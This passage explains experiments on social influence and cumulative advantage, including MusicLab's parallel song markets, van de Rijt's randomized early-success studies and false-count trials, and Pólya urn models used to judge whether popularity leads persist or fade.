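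Because nobody can rerun the book market, researchers build a small market and run several copies of it from the same start. Comparing the copies can show whether the final shares are random. A single run isn't enough because one run of a Pólya urn looks just like tosses of a biased coin. Researchers can also give randomly chosen items an early lead and see whether it lasts. Both methods need a comparison group, because shares would vary a little between copies even if everyone chose independently.

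### Eight worlds with the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called MusicLab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. The songs came from little-known bands. A student radio DJ and the music editor of a teenagers' website recognised none of them. Two experiments attracted 14,341 participants, most of them from the teenagers' website.

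Each experiment randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group and about 700 to each of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second listed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. The sorted column made popularity matter more. A visitor's chance of listening to the most popular song at the time rose from about 20% with the grid to almost 50% with the column.

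Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares the shares of all pairs of songs. It is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. They measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. For the independent group, they split the participants at random into two halves and compared those. The Gini coefficients in the table come from Salganik and Watts, and the differences in share come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the same data.

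| | Grid, random order | Column, sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Average difference in a song's share, independent halves | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Average difference in a song's share, two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.27 points |

The average song's share is only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.27 points is large. In both experiments, the worlds were more unequal and less predictable than the independent group, by more than chance would explain. Sorting the songs clearly increased inequality, since every world with the column was more unequal than every world with the grid. It also raised unpredictability by about 50%, but the evidence for that increase is weaker (p ≈ 0.06).

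### How far appeal limited the outcome

The independent group's downloads measure how much a song appealed to people who didn't know how popular it was. Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs rarely did badly in any world and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The top songs varied most in market share, while songs in the middle varied most in rank.

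Salganik and Watts also tested how well appeal predicts success. Predicting equal shares for all 48 songs in a sorted world gives an error of 0.77, summed over the songs. Using the independent group's shares instead reduces the error to 0.65, a drop of only 16%. Luck in the early downloads doesn't explain all of the remaining error, since two halves of the independent group also differ by chance.

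Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 mostly older people, in two worlds and one independent group. Seeing popularity again made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable, but the worlds seemed to differ less from each other than before. They suspect this is because people listened to twice as many songs on average, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. The older audience also had different tastes. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

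### An urn fitted to the downloads

Krumme and colleagues modelled each visit in two steps. A visitor first picks a song to listen to, with probability proportional to

V × (αA + D),

where D is the song's number of downloads so far, A is the appeal of its title, and V is the visibility of its place on the screen. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a probability q that depends on the song but not on its popularity. In this model, popularity affects what people try, and has no effect on whether they like it.

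If we ignore V for now, this is an urn that starts with α balls, divided among the songs according to appeal. Drawing a song adds a ball for it with probability q. The best fit was α = 900 for the grid and α = 200 for the sorted column. Each world had about 830 downloads with the grid and about 1,010 with the column, so the grid urn nearly doubled in size, while the column urn grew about sixfold.

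In a Pólya urn with these starting sizes and songs that were all equally good and equally visible, the downloads in a world would have determined about 48% of the variance in the final shares with the grid and 84% with the column. After n downloads, reinforcement multiplies the variance of a song's share by (α + n)/(α + 1) compared with independent choices. The square root of this factor is the expected ratio of differences between worlds to differences between independent groups, about 1.4 with the grid and 2.5 with the column. The observed ratios were about 1.6 and 3.2, so the plain Pólya urn accounts for much of the extra variation. The sorted column also reinforced popularity through position, which this calculation leaves out.

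Krumme and colleagues adjusted only α and did not test whether some power of the download count would fit better, so the fit does not establish that the feedback was exactly proportional. Their model also predicts a different long-run outcome from the Pólya urn, because songs with a higher q gain more balls per draw. With the grid, the best song's share would eventually tend to 1. With the column, a song's growth depends on q × V, so a slightly worse song that reached the top early could stay there, and its share could tend to 1 instead.

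Any takeover by one song would be very slow. Krumme and colleagues simulated 100,000 listens in a sorted world, about 40 times as many as in the experiment. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.98 it would reach if one song had every download. The average difference in a song's share between worlds fell from 1.2 points to 0.83.

### Turning the chart upside down

In another experiment, described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts recruited 12,207 participants and showed some of them false download counts. After a start-up period, they reversed the chart in two worlds by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second-last, and so on. Later downloads added to these false counts.

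Most songs with inflated counts did better than they otherwise would have, and most songs with reduced counts did worse. But the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The false chart also reduced total downloads. The two-step model can explain this, because the chart led people to try songs they were less likely to want.

Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed these data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, looking at the pairs of songs that had swapped counts. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead, and in all 20 the more appealing song then gained ground in both worlds. The swap moved the original top song to the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll through. Among the second half of the visitors who came after the swap, it still beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99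 to 58 in the other.

These findings can both be true, because a false lead can bring a song downloads it would not otherwise have had even as its share of all downloads falls. The lead lasts only if the song's share of new downloads is at least as large as its current share.

### Early success given at random

Van de Rijt and three colleagues had already tested the effect of early success on real websites in 2014. They picked 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter with no donations yet, and gave money to a random half of them. *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* reports that 70% of the funded projects later attracted other donors, compared with 39% of the rest. The Daily Dot describes the three other tests, in which the researchers rated product reviews on Epinions as "very helpful", gave awards to Wikipedia editors and signed petitions on Change.org.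 The Epinions test covered 305 reviews with no ratings yet.

A second study varied the amount of early help. Kickstarter projects given four early donations went on to receive 8.16 times as many donations as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The early donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached their funding goals. Reviews given four positive ratings went on to receive only 19% more positive ratings than reviews given none, and did slightly worse than reviews given one.

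The original petition test found no significant effect of added signatures on the rate of signing. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of added signatures. This time, petitions with more added signatures attracted more real ones, but the effect was small.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site one vote up or down as soon as the comments appeared. An upward vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised final scores by 25% on average. After a downward vote, other readers tended to correct the score. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concluded that seeing earlier ratings "creates path dependence in ratings".

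These experiments provide good evidence of reinforcement, but a reinforced lead can still fade, as it does in Friedman's urn. The feedback can even reverse. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* finds that showing people what others have given can reduce donations late in a campaign.

### Does a lead sustain itself?

Van de Rijt proposed a test that amounts to measuring the urn function. Suppose an inferior option has received a fraction x of the choices so far. If the next person picks it with a probability below x, its share falls on average. The table gives some of the values that van de Rijt calculated from earlier experiments.

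| Experiment | Share of earlier choices | Chance of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines by length, wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person has answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from, wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Signing petitions, very popular or unpopular | 99% | 52% |
| Funding projects, four early donations or one | 80% | 66% |
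| Rating reviews, four early ratings or one | 80% | 48% |
| Tasting two samples of the same wine | 100% | 66% |

The line-matching results come from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors gave the wrong answer before the real participant replied. More than a third of the participants' answers matched the actors', and the results are often cited as evidence that people follow a crowd even when they can see it is wrong. But in a long sequence of real participants, someone would soon give the right answer, and very few of the people after them would get it wrong.

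In every row, the option's chance of being chosen next is below its current share. If the same were true at every share above the option's natural level, any false lead would eventually disappear. However, a Pólya urn can produce the same pattern after a small head start if people also choose partly by appeal. Suppose two equally good projects each start with two unseen balls, which represent their appeal, and donors then add four balls for the first project and one for the second. The first project has 80% of the visible donations but only six of the nine balls, so its chance of getting the next donation is 67%, close to the 66% in the table. In this urn, the average chance stays at 67% forever.

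To tell these cases apart, we need to know what happens later in the run. If the lead is fading, each new person is less likely than the last to choose the favoured option.

### A longer run with two options

Van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants answered seven questions, each with two possible answers, such as which of two wallpapers or pieces of music they preferred. When they couldn't see other people's choices, between 31% and 41% chose A, the less popular answer. People in the main condition saw false counts that gave A about 93% of the choices at the start, with 100 to 138 votes against 7 to 9. The counts then grew with each real choice.

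The first hundred people chose A about half the time on average. Later participants chose it less often, and B, the better-liked answer, eventually had a majority of the total on all seven questions. Over the whole run of about 3,450 people, A received 38.8% of the choices on average, compared with 36.9% in the comparison group, which saw no counts. The falling chance of choosing A is evidence against a Pólya urn with unseen starting balls. In an urn with proportional feedback and greater merit for B, A's share would also fall, but towards zero instead of towards its share in the comparison group.

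A head start of about 110 votes brought A roughly 63 extra choices per question. If the urn function is a straight line that leaves A's natural share unchanged, this implies that its slope is about 0.2, compared with 1 for the Pólya urn. The gap between A's share and its natural level would then halve each time the number of votes grew 2.4-fold. Random differences between the groups make the estimate imprecise, but a slope near 1 would have kept A far ahead for the whole run.

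Another version of the experiment limited which answers people could see. For each new participant, the computer picked two earlier participants at random. If they had given the same answer, it recorded that answer again automatically. If they had given different answers, the new participant chose between them. Let p be the chance that someone who sees both answers chooses A. The urn function and drift are then

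f(x) = x² + 2px(1 − x) and F(x) = (2p − 1)x(1 − x).

A's share tends to 1 if p stays above one half and to 0 if p stays below it. No mixed share is stable, because an answer that few people have given rarely gets another chance to be chosen. In this version, 53.6% of participants chose A on a question about film stars running for president, and 55.1% chose it on one about environmental ideas. Van de Rijt counts both as lock-in on the inferior answer. For the other five questions, p was below one half.

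The evidence for an actual takeover is weaker than this suggests. With about 550 participants, the percentages have a standard error of about two points, so the true p for the film stars could easily be below one half. Even if p is 53.6%, once B is rare, the number of recorded answers has to grow about 15,000-fold to halve B's share. The experiment shows how restricting what people see can make a takeover possible, but it was far too short to produce one.

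### When neither side is better

Van de Rijt tested whether the better option recovers, but sometimes neither option has a natural advantage. Michael Macy and three colleagues studied such a case in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), using parallel worlds as in MusicLab. In two experiments with 4,581 participants in total, American Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions on a range of issues. In some worlds, they could see which party's supporters had so far favoured each position more.

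The parties disagreed much more in these worlds than in the independent groups, and the same position could become Democratic in one world and Republican in another. Early opinions therefore affected both how far apart the parties ended up and which side each took. This is consistent with the evidence that false leads fade, since there may have been no strong natural alignment for the parties to return to. But we can't tell from this result whether the alignments would have lasted, because an urn with weak feedback can also keep different majorities in different runs for a long time.

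### Lasting share, fading lead or takeover

The sorted MusicLab worlds look most like a Pólya urn over the length of the experiment. Songs ended with noticeably different shares in different worlds, and no song came close to getting every download. In van de Rijt's two-option experiment, the early lead faded. The most likely reason for the difference is that people choosing between two visible answers can ignore the counts, while people faced with 48 unfamiliar songs have to decide which ones to try. Krumme and colleagues found that this was the decision that popularity affected.

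Van de Rijt thinks MusicLab's early leads were fading too. To test this, he compared each world's ranking with the independent group's ranking in the first and second halves of the downloads. With the grid, the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 expected from a similar number of independent downloads. With the sorted column, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, short of the corresponding benchmark of 0.75, and one of the sorted worlds moved slightly away from the independent ranking.

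Rankings in different worlds can become more alike without the shares converging. A song can rank first in two worlds with 6% of downloads in one and 15% in the other. Van de Rijt accepts this distinction and does not dispute that success in MusicLab was unpredictable when measured by share. He claims that popularity can exaggerate the difference between a better and a worse song but will usually not reverse their order permanently.

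Salganik and colleagues observed that inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end, and inferred that more participants would probably not have changed the results much. But we would also expect these measures to level off in an urn where leads fade slowly. In one grid world, the effect of an early accident faded. The seventh visitor downloaded nearly every song, which made the shares almost equal for a while, but that world ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, much like the others.

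If the true urn function had a slope of 0.9 near the songs' natural shares, every early lead would eventually disappear. In the grid version, the drift back toward those shares would have removed only about 6% of a lead while the fitted urn grew from 900 balls to about 1,730. In the sorted column, it would have removed about 17%. Eight worlds are too few to distinguish such small changes from chance. Halving a lead in the sorted version would take about 200,000 downloads per world, roughly 200 times as many as each world collected.

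Feedback could be stronger or weaker in real markets than in these experiments. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger where advertising, reviews and media coverage also favour what is already popular. But new songs keep arriving in real markets and can displace the old ones, whereas the MusicLab list never changed.
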